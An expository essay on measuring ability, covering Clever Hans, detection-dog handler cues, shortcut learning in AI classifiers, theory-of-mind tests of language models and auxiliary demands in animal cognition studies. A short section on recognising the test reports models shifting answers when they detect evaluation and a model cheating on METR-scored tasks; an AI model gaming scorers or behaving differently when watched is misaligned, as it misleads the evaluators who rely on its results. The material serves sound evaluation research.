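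Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialised models may get low overall scores despite being very capable in their own field, and it publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a model with an overall score of 160 would be expected to. *A four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index* replaces the single scale with four, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models. Other projects are still adopting the single scale. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research, adapts Epoch AI's method to give each agent one strength score, although the resulting ranking is almost the same as ranking by simple pass rate.

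Another objection is that the scale's units may not be equal. Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that capability scales may preserve only the order of models. If one stretched the upper half of the scale and reshaped every benchmark's curve to match, the predictions would stay the same. Equal steps on the scale represent equal gains in capability only if the logistic curve is the right shape, and benchmark scores alone cannot establish that. A claim that progress has sped up therefore needs more support than a claim that one model is ahead of another.

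Epoch AI offers two explanations for the strength of the first component. In a "deep" world, unrelated tasks depend on one underlying ability, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic has concentrated on agentic coding and its models have not become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

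Tasks that no developer had prepared for would show the difference, because a model's general capability should predict its score on them in a deep world but might not in a contingent one. Epoch AI suggests looking for an unusual benchmark that has not leaked into training and checking whether scores on it correlate with scores on other benchmarks. But outsiders do not know what the models were trained on, so they cannot tell which tasks would be unusual for a given model.

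## Right answers from unintended cues

Factor analysis and DIF statistics compare many test-takers, but in 1904 a group of Berlin psychologists had only one, a horse called Hans, and had to find out by experiment what his right answers meant. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, had spent four years teaching him with wooden pins, a counting frame and a chart of letters. Hans answered by tapping his right forefoot and got bread or carrots for correct answers. He seemed to add, multiply, read, name musical notes and know the calendar. He also answered other people when von Osten was away, which made an ordinary circus trick unlikely.

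Hans was responding to small movements that his questioners did not know they were making. Psychologists now call it a Clever Hans effect when a correct response comes from a cue the tester did not intend to give.

### The commission of 1904

Thirteen men examined the horse Hans on 11 and 12 September 1904, among them a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) reprints their report. They had asked only whether anyone was helping Hans on purpose, and they agreed that nobody was. They also said they had ruled out "unintentional signs of the kind which are at present familiar", and they recommended a serious investigation.

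Many people took this to mean that Hans could think, a question the commission had not tried to answer. Stumpf explains the cautious wording in his introduction to the book. The circus manager knew the signals that trainers use and would have noticed them, deliberate or not, but an unintended signal of an unknown kind was still possible. Stumpf expected to find a faint whisper and did not believe that a horse could see a movement the circus manager had missed.

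### Two separate variables

The investigation ran from 13 October to 29 November, mostly in a tent in von Osten's courtyard. Oskar Pfungst, who worked at Stumpf's institute, conducted the experiments. He asked most of the questions himself, because Hans soon answered him as readily as he answered von Osten.

Pfungst first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. To test reading, he showed Hans a number on a card that nobody else could see. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans heard both. Pfungst alternated these trials with ones in which the questioner knew the answer, so that tiredness or bad temper could not explain the horse's failures.

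| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tap the number on a card | 98% of 42 trials | 8% of 49 trials |
| Find a given word among several placards | 100% of 14 trials | 0% of 12 trials |
| Add two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 trials | 3 of 31 trials |

These results show that Hans's answers depended on the questioner, but not how the information reached him. Pfungst therefore fitted Hans with large blinders and asked him for numbers that the questioner knew. Hans answered correctly in 89 per cent of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6 per cent of the 35 in which he could not. In another 11 trials, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had seen past the blinders, and Hans answered 18 per cent of those correctly.

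Popular accounts often merge the two experiments. Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence* reports that Hans was correct 89 per cent of the time when von Osten knew the answer and Hans could see him, and 6 per cent when von Osten did not know it. Both figures come from the blinder trials, and the questioner knew the answer in the 6 per cent condition. The article also dates the investigation to 1907, but it took place in 1904. Horse Journals' *Clever Hans* reports that the German board of education appointed Stumpf to investigate, but Stumpf wrote that nobody had delegated the commission.

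Pfungst varied both what the questioner knew and what Hans could see, and an account that merges the two tests loses part of his argument. With only the questioner's knowledge varied, the signal could still have been a sound, a smell or a touch. If Pfungst had varied only what Hans could see, someone defending the horse's ability could have said that Hans needed to watch his teacher to concentrate.

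### The movements

After asking a question, people bent forward slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they relaxed, their heads jerked up a little, and he stopped. Pfungst first noticed this in von Osten, then discovered that he was doing it himself.

The questioners might have moved because the horse had stopped, rather than the reverse. To check, one observer timed the questioner's head movements with a stopwatch while another timed the horse's foot. With Pfungst as questioner, the horse never seemed to move first. With the explorer Schillings, who had often exhibited Hans, it seemed to do so in only a few trials.

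The order was less clear with von Osten, whose movements were the smallest. In one observer's first series, the horse seemed to move first in 56 per cent of trials. Pfungst attributed this to the observer's lack of practice, since von Osten mostly moved first in the later series, as expected.

Pfungst got better evidence by making the movements on purpose. When he lowered his head without bending his body, Hans began to tap in 29 of 30 trials. If Pfungst asked for 13 but stayed bent until the count reached 20, Hans tapped 20. Hans also tapped faster when Pfungst leaned further forward. Von Osten leaned further when he expected a large number, and admirers had taken the faster tapping as a sign of intelligence.

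Pfungst then played the horse's part in a laboratory. Twenty-five people, including children of five and six, stood beside him and thought of a number while he tapped with his hand until he saw a signal to stop. None of them knew what he was watching for, and all but two made the same kind of movement. In another experiment, 12 people thought of a word such as "up", "left" or "yes", chosen from four or six possibilities. Pfungst named the right word in 73 per cent of 350 trials by watching their heads and eyes.

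Pfungst also attached levers to the heads of four people and recorded their movements on a rotating drum. The upward jerk averaged 1 millimetre and ranged from 0.1 to 2.3 millimetres. The often-repeated figure of a fraction of a millimetre for von Osten is an estimate from these recordings. Pfungst thought that von Osten's head moved by a fifth of a millimetre at most.

The role reversal shows that the cue was not peculiar to von Osten. Most people who know an answer and wait tensely for it will give the signal, so replacing him with another honest questioner could not have made the test fair. Pfungst found it hard to suppress his own movements even after he had discovered them.

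### Detection dogs and their handlers

Police dogs that search for drugs or explosives work beside a handler who often has a belief about where the target is. Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer tested whether that belief affects the result in *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (2011). Eighteen dog-and-handler teams each completed two sets of four short searches. In each set, one search had nothing added, one had a paper marker, one had a hidden decoy of food or a toy, and one had a marker at the decoy. The researchers told the handlers that the markers showed where the target scent was. There was no drug or explosive scent anywhere, so every alert was wrong.

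The handlers reported 225 alerts in these 144 searches. The average number of alerts did not differ between the four conditions, but searches with no alerts were more common where there was no marker. In the marked searches, handlers reported more alerts at the marker than elsewhere. The markers also drew more alerts than the hidden sausages and tennis balls that interested the dogs, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Drug Detection Dogs*.

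The markers therefore affected where handlers reported alerts, but it is uncertain how. A handler might have slowed down or stared at the marker, and the dog might have responded. UC Davis (2011), the researchers' university, suggested unintentional cues like these as a possible cause. Alternatively, the handler might have seen an alert because he expected one, even though the dog had done nothing special. DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020), in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, point out that nobody had directly observed the dogs' behaviour to find out which explanation was right. They also object that handlers in real searches are usually unsure whether a target is present, whereas these handlers had been deceived.

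DeChant and colleagues had 20 professional and 39 sport teams search three areas, of which only the first two contained a target. Half of the handlers knew there were two targets and that one area was empty. This knowledge did not change the number of false alerts. In the empty area, 40 per cent of the professional teams and 51 per cent of the sport teams gave at least one false alert.

This is weak evidence against an effect of belief, because the information apparently did not change what the handlers believed. Both groups reported similar expectations of finding a target in the last area. Half of the professional teams had missed the target in the first area, so a handler who knew that there were two might well have kept looking for the second. Another experiment compared searches when the experimenter watched and when she faced a wall. Accuracy was statistically similar, but the handler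 did not know the target's location in either case, so the comparison tested only for cues from the experimenter.

### When a cue produces right answers

A cue can raise a score only if the test contains it and the test-taker can detect it and has reason to use it. The last two conditions depend on the test-taker. The spectators in the courtyard watched the same questioners as Hans did but didn't notice them nodding. A pupil who could multiply would have had little reason to watch the teacher's head, even with eyes as good as the horse's. The same cue can therefore raise one system's score without affecting another's.

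Suppose two systems each know 40 per cent of the answers on a test and would get the rest wrong without help. Half of the items contain a cue to the right answer, spread evenly over the questions the systems know and those they don't. One system can't detect the cue and scores 40 per cent. The other follows it, gets half of the remaining 60 per cent right as well, and scores 70 per cent, the same as a system that knows 70 per cent of the answers and doesn't use the cue. Differential item functioning (DIF) statistics might find the cued items if the uncued ones can serve as anchors. If every item contains the cue, its effect looks like greater ability.

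The cues an AI system can detect depend on its inputs and design, and which of them are rewarded depends mostly on its training. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) give an early example in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*. They studied an older kind of image classifier, long since replaced by deep networks. About a fifth of the horse photographs in its data had a source tag in the corner, and the classifier had learned to use the tag. It stopped recognising a horse when the researchers removed the tag, and it labelled a car as a horse when they added one. A deep network with different prior training was about as accurate on horses but relied on the animal itself.

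The test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so the tag worked as a cue in both. Keeping test items out of training, the usual precaution in machine learning, does not protect against a cue that both sets share.

In that case, training with labels rewarded use of the tag. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models*, found similar effects in models that learn from images without labels. These models learn general descriptions of images, which other developers use for their own tasks. In medical and industrial examples, systems built on these descriptions did markedly worse when the mix of images changed in plausible ways. A developer may therefore inherit a dependence on an irrelevant feature from a model that someone else trained without any particular test in mind.

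### Familiar stories about false beliefs

Language models can pick up cues from the form of a question. Psychologists test theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others, with stories about mistaken beliefs. In one type, a character finds a closed bag labelled "chocolate" that contains popcorn, and the test-taker must say what the character thinks is inside. A model that has read many such stories could answer "chocolate" because the label is usually the correct answer in them.

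In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made the bag of popcorn transparent, among other changes. The character could now see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still tended to give the answer that fitted the original story. In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023) tested a wider range of models on six tasks and concluded that the models had some theory-of-mind ability, but that it was far from robust.

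Results for somewhat newer models were less uniform. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, found that GPT-4 matched or exceeded people on false beliefs but did poorly on stories about social blunders, where Llama 2 did better than people. The right answer in those stories was that the speaker had not known something. When the researchers varied how likely it was that the speaker knew, they found that Llama 2's advantage was illusory, and that it may have been inclined to attribute ignorance. GPT-4 had failed mainly because it was reluctant to commit to a conclusion, so its poor results on the original stories understated its ability.

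Developers have since replaced all of these models, so their failures and successes may not apply to current ones. A current model that answers the transparent-bag test correctly may be tracking what the character can see, or it may have learned from published discussions of the test.

### Recognising the test

A test-taker can also respond to the fact that it is being tested. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models display human-like social desirability biases in Big Five personality surveys*, varied how many questionnaire items a model saw at once. Showing more items made the purpose easier to recognise, and answers moved towards the socially desirable end of each trait, by 1.2 human standard deviations for GPT-4 and almost 1 for Llama 3. The cue came from seeing the items together, so an analyst who checked them one by one would have missed it.

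*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models distinguish tests from ordinary use. On a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

When software scores a task, a system may also look for a way to satisfy the scorer without doing the task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. In June 2026 its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. The highest figure is at least 23 times the lowest, although all three come from the same behaviour.

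No scoring rule recovers the model's ability from these attempts. Counting them as failures assumes the model could not do the task, when it may have cheated only because that was easier. Counting them as successes measures how well it satisfies the scorer. Leaving them out assumes that the model cheats equally often on tasks it could and could not have done properly. METR itself does not regard the figures as robust. A comparison with a model that rarely cheats would depend more on the scoring rule than on any difference in skill.

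### Controls and their limits

The standard protection against cues from people is a blind tester, who does not know the right answer. In *Investigation of the Impact of Extraneous Odours on the Detection Capability*, a study of explosive-detection dogs, neither the handler nor the chief operator knew which box held the target. The handler also turned away from the dog until a light showed whether its choice was correct.

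Blinding works only if it covers everybody the test-taker can perceive. When Pfungst asked the horse Hans for the weekdays of 14 dates, Hans got 4 right even though the questioner did not know the answers, but the horse's keeper was present and had worked out those four. Software that presents questions to an AI model gives no facial cues, but whoever wrote the questions knew the answers, and blinding the software does not remove any hints in the wording.

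Removing a suspected cue also deals with hints in the material, but the removal has to be complete. Pfungst learned this from an earlier set of blinders that were too small. When Hans wore them, he was right in 24 per cent of the trials in which he could not see the questioner and in 72 per cent of those in which it was doubtful whether he could. Counting the doubtful trials as unseen, as von Osten did, gives a success rate of about 53 per cent and makes it look as if Hans could answer without seeing anyone.

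Removing a cue can also disturb the test-taker in other ways. Hans had never resisted being tied, but he tore at the lines when the blinders hid his questioner. Pfungst could rule out discomfort as the cause of the errors because Hans answered correctly in the same blinders when the questioner stepped into view. Without such a comparison, a drop in the score might reflect an auxiliary demand introduced by the control.

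A tester can only remove a cue that he has thought of, and he may find support for the wrong one. Von Osten believed that his horse Hans could hear questions that people spoke silently in their minds. When he blocked the supposed sound, Hans gave wrong answers in 95 per cent of 20 trials. When he let it through, Hans gave no wrong answers in 28 trials. Pfungst repeated the trials and got correct answers with the sound blocked. Von Osten had expected the failures, and his expectation had presumably affected his movements.

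A tester can keep a suspected cue in an item but alter the item so that the cue points to the wrong answer, as in the story with the transparent bag. A system that follows the cue will then make a predictable mistake. But a wrong answer may also mean that the alteration made the question harder or less clear, so human participants should take the altered version too. A right answer rules out only that cue, since the system may have used another one that survived the alteration. Once the altered items are published, later models may also have learned their answers.

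## Demands that hide an animal's ability

A pigeon may fail a test because it lacks the ability the test is meant to measure, or because it is too well fed to work for grain, cannot see the display clearly or cannot operate the switch. Anything a test requires besides the ability itself is an auxiliary demand. Auxiliary demands make an animal look less able than it is, which is the opposite of the error caused by cues like those Clever Hans followed.

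Suppose 80 per cent of the animals in one species have an ability, but only half of the animals, whether or not they have it, pay attention to the apparatus. Forty per cent will pass the test. In a second species, every animal pays attention but only 40 per cent have the ability, so 40 per cent will pass there too. The pass rates do not show that the ability is twice as common in the first species. If an experimenter found a way to hold every animal's attention, the first species' pass rate would rise to 80 per cent and the second's would stay at 40 per cent.

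### Macphail's null hypothesis

Psychologists had expected the species most closely related to humans to do best on learning tasks. In *Vertebrate Intelligence* (1985), the British psychologist Euan Macphail pointed out that they had struggled to show that any difference in performance came from intellect rather than perception or motivation. One explanation was that critics exaggerated the influence of perception and motivation. Another was that each species has learning mechanisms fitted to its own way of life, which nobody can properly compare. Macphail found neither convincing and preferred the hypothesis that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence, and that humans owe their superiority to an inborn capacity for language.

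Macphail (1987), in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, explained why failing a test is weak evidence that a species lacks an ability. He called hunger, the appeal of the reward, and the sensory and motor demands of a task "contextual variables", a term he took from the psychologist M. E. Bitterman. Researchers cannot make these variables equal for two species, because it makes no sense to ask whether a goldfish is as hungry as a rat. Everyone agrees that species differ in eyesight and in what they can do with their limbs, but a difference in intellect has to be proved. Macphail also pointed out that researchers had often denied a species some capacity after a failed experiment, and that others had later demonstrated it.

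One success refutes the claim that pigeons cannot do something, but no single failure can establish it. Nor can we conclude anything about pigeons from a chimpanzee's success until somebody has seriously tried to teach pigeons the same thing. This asymmetry favours Macphail's hypothesis, since its defenders can always blame a failure on an untested variable. In *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis*, Thomas complained that Macphail would accept a difference only after consistent reports of failure, although failures are hard to publish because contextual variables make them hard to interpret.

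Macphail also moved too quickly from "nobody has demonstrated a difference" to "there is no difference", as the neuroscientist Horace Barlow objected in a commentary on the 1987 article. The name "null hypothesis" makes this step look more legitimate than it is. A null hypothesis has a special status in a statistical test because of how the experiment and the calculation work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that a general claim about animal minds has no such status, so anyone who prefers it must give reasons. The claim that all vertebrates are equally intelligent needs reasons too.

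### Varying the conditions within each species

Bitterman proposed a way to deal with contextual variables long before Macphail made them famous. If researchers cannot equate conditions between species, they can vary them within each species and see whether the result changes. *The Comparative Analysis of Learning* (Bitterman, 1975) gives an example. Rats that received food on a random half of their training trials typically keep responding for longer, once the food stops, than rats that received it on every trial. African mouthbreeders, a kind of fish, did the opposite. The fish might have been less hungry than the rats, so Bitterman reported their results at two levels of hunger, one moderate and one much stronger. The fish with consistent rewards persisted longer at both levels, so hunger is an unlikely explanation.

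He and Macphail disagreed most sharply about another effect of reward. In a 1942 experiment, rats ran down an alley for 256 food pellets. When the experimenter cut the reward to 16 pellets, they slowed down, as if disappointed, until they ran more slowly than rats that had only ever received 16. In a similar experiment in 1967, goldfish swam for 40 worms and then for 4, and they did not slow down. Goldfish that had received 4 worms from the start swam more slowly than those receiving 40, so the fish were sensitive to the size of the reward but apparently not to the change.

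Macphail replied that rats do not always show the effect either. Rats switched from a strong to a weak sugar solution did not run down an alley more slowly than was usual for the weak solution, although the effect appeared when experimenters measured drinking instead of running. Rats about 24 days old showed it clearly with milk but only marginally with pellets. The goldfish might therefore have needed a different reward or measure to show it.

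Bitterman answered in a commentary that researchers had already tried several rewards, including pellets, live worms and liquid food, and several measures, including swimming speed, striking a target and feeding. None of the competent experiments had found the effect in goldfish. It had also failed to appear in toads and painted turtles, but monkeys, chimpanzees and two species of marsupial showed it. He thought the mechanism might have evolved in a reptilian ancestor of birds and mammals. The comparison across species is a stronger argument than the goldfish results alone, because unsuitable rewards in separate experiments would be unlikely to produce failures that follow the evolutionary tree.

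Even so, systematic variation cannot exclude every alternative. Contextual variables may interact, so that worms work as a reward only in warm water and only with long gaps between trials. Testing every combination of five variables at four levels each would take 4⁵ = 1,024 conditions, and there might be a sixth variable that nobody has thought of. Bitterman accepted that researchers can only sample the possibilities. In his view, a difference between species becomes more plausible as one species shows an effect across a wider range of conditions and the other fails to show it across a wider range too. Rats sometimes reverse a learned choice more readily after extra training on the original choice, but more often they do not, so two failures to find this effect in fish are very weak evidence that fish differ from rats.

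Later work on pigeons supports Macphail's caution. In a matching task, an animal sees a sample, such as a circle, and must then choose the circle over another shape. If it has learned the general rule "choose the one that matches", it should also succeed with new shapes or colours. Early studies found little good evidence that pigeons learned the rule, while monkeys and chimpanzees did. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*, trace much of the difference to two details of the training:

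| Animals | Pecks or presses required on the sample | Stimuli in training | Success with new stimuli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigeons | 0 or 1 | 3 | No |
| Pigeons | 10 or 20 | 3 | Yes |
| Pigeons | 20 | 2 | No |
| Monkeys | 1 | 2 | Yes |

Pigeons tend to memorise the whole display. Two stimuli can form only four displays, and a pigeon can learn whether to peck left or right for each one. Three stimuli can form twelve, which makes memorising harder and the rule more useful. Requiring 20 pecks at the sample before the choices appear also separates the sample from the rest of the display. With both changes, the pigeons' results closely resembled those of monkeys, and both species failed when the two new stimuli were shapes.

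Colombo and Scarf conclude that species do not differ in kind, and that the main difference in "intelligence" is how much a researcher must adjust the conditions. This concedes more than Macphail would have liked. A preference for memorising displays is a fact about how pigeons learn, unlike poor eyesight or a full stomach, and a psychologist needs to know about it to predict what a pigeon will do in an ordinary matching task.

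### Dogs and hidden objects

By about 12 months, children search correctly for a toy they have watched somebody hide. By about two years, they can solve a harder problem called invisible displacement. The experimenter puts the toy in a small container, moves the container behind a screen, secretly leaves the toy there and shows the child the empty container. The child must infer that the toy is behind the screen. The psychologist Jean Piaget regarded solving this problem as evidence of a mature understanding that objects continue to exist when out of sight.

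In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz use dogs as an example of an animal that a test underestimated. They write that dogs did poorly on invisible displacement, so early studies concluded that they could not track hidden objects, but later research found that the dogs had been following the container instead of the reward. The history is more complicated, because researchers in the early 1990s reported that dogs could solve the problem, although they made more errors than when the object went straight behind the screen. Others later questioned this success because the dogs might have used the container's final position or the experimenter's location as a cue. The container may therefore have helped dogs in some arrangements and misled them in others.

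In *The use of a displacement device negatively affects the performance of dogs*, Müller, Riemer and colleagues (2014) tested dogs on visible displacement, where the dog sees which hiding place the object enters and has nothing to infer. The dogs still did worse when the experimenter used a container to move the object. Some failures on the invisible version may therefore have nothing to do with inference. But this does not show that dogs could make the inference without the container.

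A different experiment, with 34 dogs, used a beam with a large box at each end instead of the small container. When the dogs saw food go into one box and nothing moved afterwards, they chose correctly 94 per cent of the time. When the experimenter gave the beam a half-turn (180 degrees) in front of them, they failed to find the food. The apparatus looks the same after a half-turn, but an empty box now stands where the full one was. After a quarter-turn, neither box stands there, and dogs that watched a quarter-turn did find the food. They failed when a screen hid the quarter-turn, so they were probably not relying on smell. Children aged two and a half and several species of great ape also have trouble with a half-turn, so a dog's failure on it is poor evidence of a limitation specific to dogs.

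Zentall and Pattison argue in *Now You See It, Now You Don't* that dogs do understand invisible displacement, by which they mean cases where the container holding the object moves. A dog could solve such a problem by watching the right box. In Piaget's version, the object leaves the container, and the dog has to infer this. The beam experiment shows that the half-turn had hidden an ability to keep track of food in a moving box. It is weaker evidence that dogs can make the inference in Piaget's version, because the task did not require it.

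Zentall and Pattison also report evidence from violation-of-expectancy tests, which measure whether an animal looks longer at an outcome that should surprise it. The animal does not have to search in these tests, so it is not tempted to run to a familiar place. However, it may look longer at a scene for reasons unrelated to a hidden object, which introduces a different uncertainty.

### Marks and mirrors

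In 1970 the psychologist Gordon Gallup gave chimpanzees ten days to get used to a mirror. He then anaesthetised them and dabbed red dye above one eye and on one ear, where they could not see it without a mirror. After they woke up, they touched the marks much more often when the mirror was there, but monkeys did not. Gallup took this as evidence that chimpanzees recognise themselves and have a concept of self.

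To pass the mirror test, an animal must, besides recognising itself, see well, be willing to look at the face in the mirror, be able to reach the mark and care enough to touch it. Two elephants failed in 1989 with a fairly small mirror that they could not touch. In 2006 Joshua Plotnik, Frans de Waal and Diana Reiss gave three elephants at the Bronx Zoo a mirror roughly two and a half metres square. One of them, Happy, repeatedly touched a white cross above her eye with her trunk. The other two ignored their marks. Elephants often cover themselves with mud and dust, so a spot of paint may not interest them. One success among three elephants is weak evidence of how common self-recognition is among elephants, but it makes the earlier failures inconclusive.

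Children's results on the mirror test vary greatly with circumstances. Most North American children pass by about the age of two. Tanya Broesch and colleagues reported in 2011 that only 2 of 82 Kenyan children aged 18 months to 6 years passed a version of the test. The other 80 presumably had a sense of self, but they may have been unsure what the unfamiliar adult expected or whether they were allowed to remove the mark.

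The cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off other fish, has caused the most argument. Masanori Kohda and colleagues reported in 2019 that three of four wrasse scraped their throats after seeing a mark there in a mirror. Critics suspected that the mark, which the researchers had injected under the skin, was irritating the fish. In further experiments that Kohda's group published in 2022, all 14 new fish scraped their throats when they had a brown mark and a mirror, but not when the mirror was absent. Seeing another fish with the same mark did not make them scrape either. Deliberately deep injections made fish scrape without a mirror, so irritation can cause the behaviour, but it does not explain why the other fish scraped only when they could see their reflection.

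Blue and green marks had no effect. Brown marks look like the parasites that wrasse search for, so the fish have a reason to remove them. Bitterman recommended varying tests in this way. If Kohda's group had used only green dye, they would have recorded a complete failure by a species that passes with brown.

A pass is harder to interpret than a failure caused by a mark of the wrong colour. Gallup finds the evidence for most species other than great apes unconvincing, and he connects self-recognition with an ability to reflect on one's own mental states. Kohda and colleagues think that psychologists must either revise their view of self-awareness in animals or doubt that the mirror test measures it. De Waal has argued that self-awareness comes in degrees, instead of being present in some species and absent in others. The wrasse results are good evidence that the fish connect the reflection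 with their own bodies, but neither these results nor a chimpanzee's success shows whether the animal can think about itself in any richer sense. That would require a further argument that the two abilities occur together.

Dogs generally ignore marks that they see in a mirror, but they rely heavily on smell. In 2017 Alexandra Horowitz presented 36 dogs with canisters containing the scent of their own urine, either alone or with another odour added. The dogs sniffed their own scent for longer when it had been altered. This test removes the visual demand, but it also removes the part of the mirror test in which the animal reaches for its own body. A dog might spend longer on the altered sample because the added odour is new to it, or because an unusual mixture is interesting whichever dog it comes from.

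The scent test illustrates a general difficulty. Each change that makes a test easier for another species to take also gives the researcher more to prove about the new test. Macphail cites a 1981 experiment in which pigeons, after training, passed an analogue of the mirror test. Gallup objected that the analogue differed from the original. Macphail replied that such differences are inevitable and do not show that pigeons lack what chimpanzees have. That is true, but the differences also weaken any claim that the pigeons have it.

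### Food in a transparent tube

In one of the largest comparisons of animals on a common test, *The evolution of self-control* (2014), Evan MacLean and colleagues tested 567 animals from 36 species, including apes, monkeys, elephants, dogs, rodents and birds. One of the two tasks used a cylinder with open ends and food in the middle. An animal first learned to get the food from an opaque cylinder by going to one end, and then had ten trials with a transparent one. It passed a trial if it went to an open end without first touching the front of the cylinder. Success was supposed to require self-control, since the animal had to resist reaching straight for the visible food.

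Great apes did very well on the two tasks. Across species, absolute brain volume predicted performance better than brain size relative to body size did. The researchers suggested that larger brains had made greater self-control possible.

Two years later Can Kabadayi and colleagues gave the cylinder task to three members of the crow family. Ravens were correct on every trial, jackdaws on 97 per cent and New Caledonian crows on 92 per cent. These scores were level with those of great apes, although a chimpanzee's brain is more than 20 times as large as a raven's. Using neuron count instead of brain volume may not save the theory. Parrots, like birds of the crow family, pack many neurons into a small brain, but the four parrot species that Kabadayi and colleagues tested in 2017 did much worse than the crows and improved markedly over the trials. The researchers concluded that either parrots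 are poor at controlling their movements or the cylinder task is a poor measure of that control.

Improvement over trials is a reason to suspect that the task measures more than self-control. An animal that bumps into a transparent cylinder may be unable to restrain itself, or it may not know that something solid is in the way. Training with an opaque cylinder teaches it where the openings are but nothing about transparent surfaces. Two species with equal self-control could therefore get different scores because only one lives in enclosures with windows. Suppose neither species has any trouble with restraint, but animals new to transparent material need four collisions to learn about it. Over ten trials, they will score 6 and experienced animals will score 10.

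Jayden van Horik and colleagues tested this possibility with pheasants in 2018. They reared the birds under the same conditions and gave them two tasks, one with a transparent cylinder and one with a transparent barrier. Experience with either task improved performance on the other, so the birds had evidently learned something general about transparent obstacles. Birds that were more persistent on a third task also made more mistakes, perhaps because they wanted the food more. A bird's scores on the first two tasks showed little consistency, although both were meant to measure the same kind of restraint.

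These findings concern differences within one species, so they do not prove that prior experience produced the pattern among the 36 species. Experience would explain the link with brain size only if larger-brained animals had generally seen more transparent objects or learned about them more quickly. Quick learning is also an ability, but not the one the task was supposed to measure. A better comparison would first give every animal experience with transparent surfaces and then check whether the differences between species remained.

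### Apes and children

Apes and children in comparative studies differ in upbringing as well as species. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues published results from a battery of 16 tasks given to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The battery covered both reasoning about the physical world, such as locating a reward, comparing quantities and choosing a suitable tool, and social skills, such as copying a solution, following a gaze and understanding a pointing gesture.

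| Group | Physical tasks, average correct | Social tasks, average correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | 36% |
| Orangutans | 59% | 33% |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that young children have special skills for learning from other people, rather than more general intelligence than apes. Their design is better than a comparison on one task because, if captivity or nervousness had simply made the chimpanzees perform badly, they should have fallen behind on the physical tasks as well.

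David Leavens, Kim Bard and William Hopkins have objected to this kind of comparison in several articles, including *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*. The children had grown up among people who pointed things out to them, whereas the apes had experienced much less of this. The experimenter was the same species as the children. Captive apes also usually take such tests from behind a barrier, and children do not. They argue that when species, upbringing and procedure all differ, a comparison cannot show which of the three caused the difference in results. Matching scores on physical tasks do not fully answer this objection, because inexperience with human communication could particularly affect performance on the social tasks.

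In 2011 a group that included Hopkins compared apes from ordinary zoos and laboratories with apes that had grown up in rich communication with people. The apes with this upbringing did better, especially on communication tasks, and their scores were very similar to the children's published scores. Few apes have been raised this way, and they may not be typical in other respects. Still, the result shows that upbringing can change scores on these tasks a great deal, so the gap in the table does not measure a fixed difference between species.

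Michael Tomasello and Josep Call had already answered a similar criticism in 2008 from the primatologist Christophe Boesch, who had argued that captive apes are a poor basis for conclusions about what apes can do because they lack the challenges of life in the wild. Tomasello and Call agreed that fieldwork comes first, because it reveals what animals do and "sets the problem", but held that only experiments can determine which cognitive skill underlies a behaviour. Captivity also does not seem to hold apes back in general, since captive apes develop some skills, such as pointing and certain kinds of tool use, that wild apes do not show.

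This is a convincing defence of experiments on captive apes, but comparing those apes with children is still a problem. If a human environment gives apes new skills, the amount and kind of human contact must affect their scores, as Leavens and colleagues maintain. At most, the 2007 results show that children with an ordinary upbringing outperform apes with an ordinary captive upbringing on these social tasks.

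Comparisons can also be unfair to humans. In one experiment, young chimpanzees remembered the positions of briefly displayed numerals better than human adults did. Goto (2025) points out that people later equalled or exceeded the chimpanzee's performance when they too had practised the task. In another case, chimpanzees avoided a hole in a table even when it could not trap food, which suggested that they did not understand how the hole worked, but human adults avoided it too. Goto recommends that researchers limit people to the same instructions, viewing conditions and movements as the animals before treating human success as the standard. He considers it impossible to give different species an identical task. A more realistic aim is to adapt the apparatus so that it makes the same functional demand on each species.

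### Test batteries and a general factor

Researchers can also use psychometrics to find out what a task measures in animals. In *Comparative psychometrics* (2018), Christoph Völter and colleagues argued that researchers should study differences between individuals of the same species. If the cylinder task and other tests of restraint depend on one ability, animals that do well on one should tend to do well on the rest. Völter and colleagues reviewed the available studies and found no clear pattern of this kind. They recommended first checking whether an animal's score on each task is stable over time, then using batteries that measure several abilities, each in several ways. If tasks with the same apparatus shared an auxiliary demand, their scores would then correlate even when the tasks were meant to measure different abilities.

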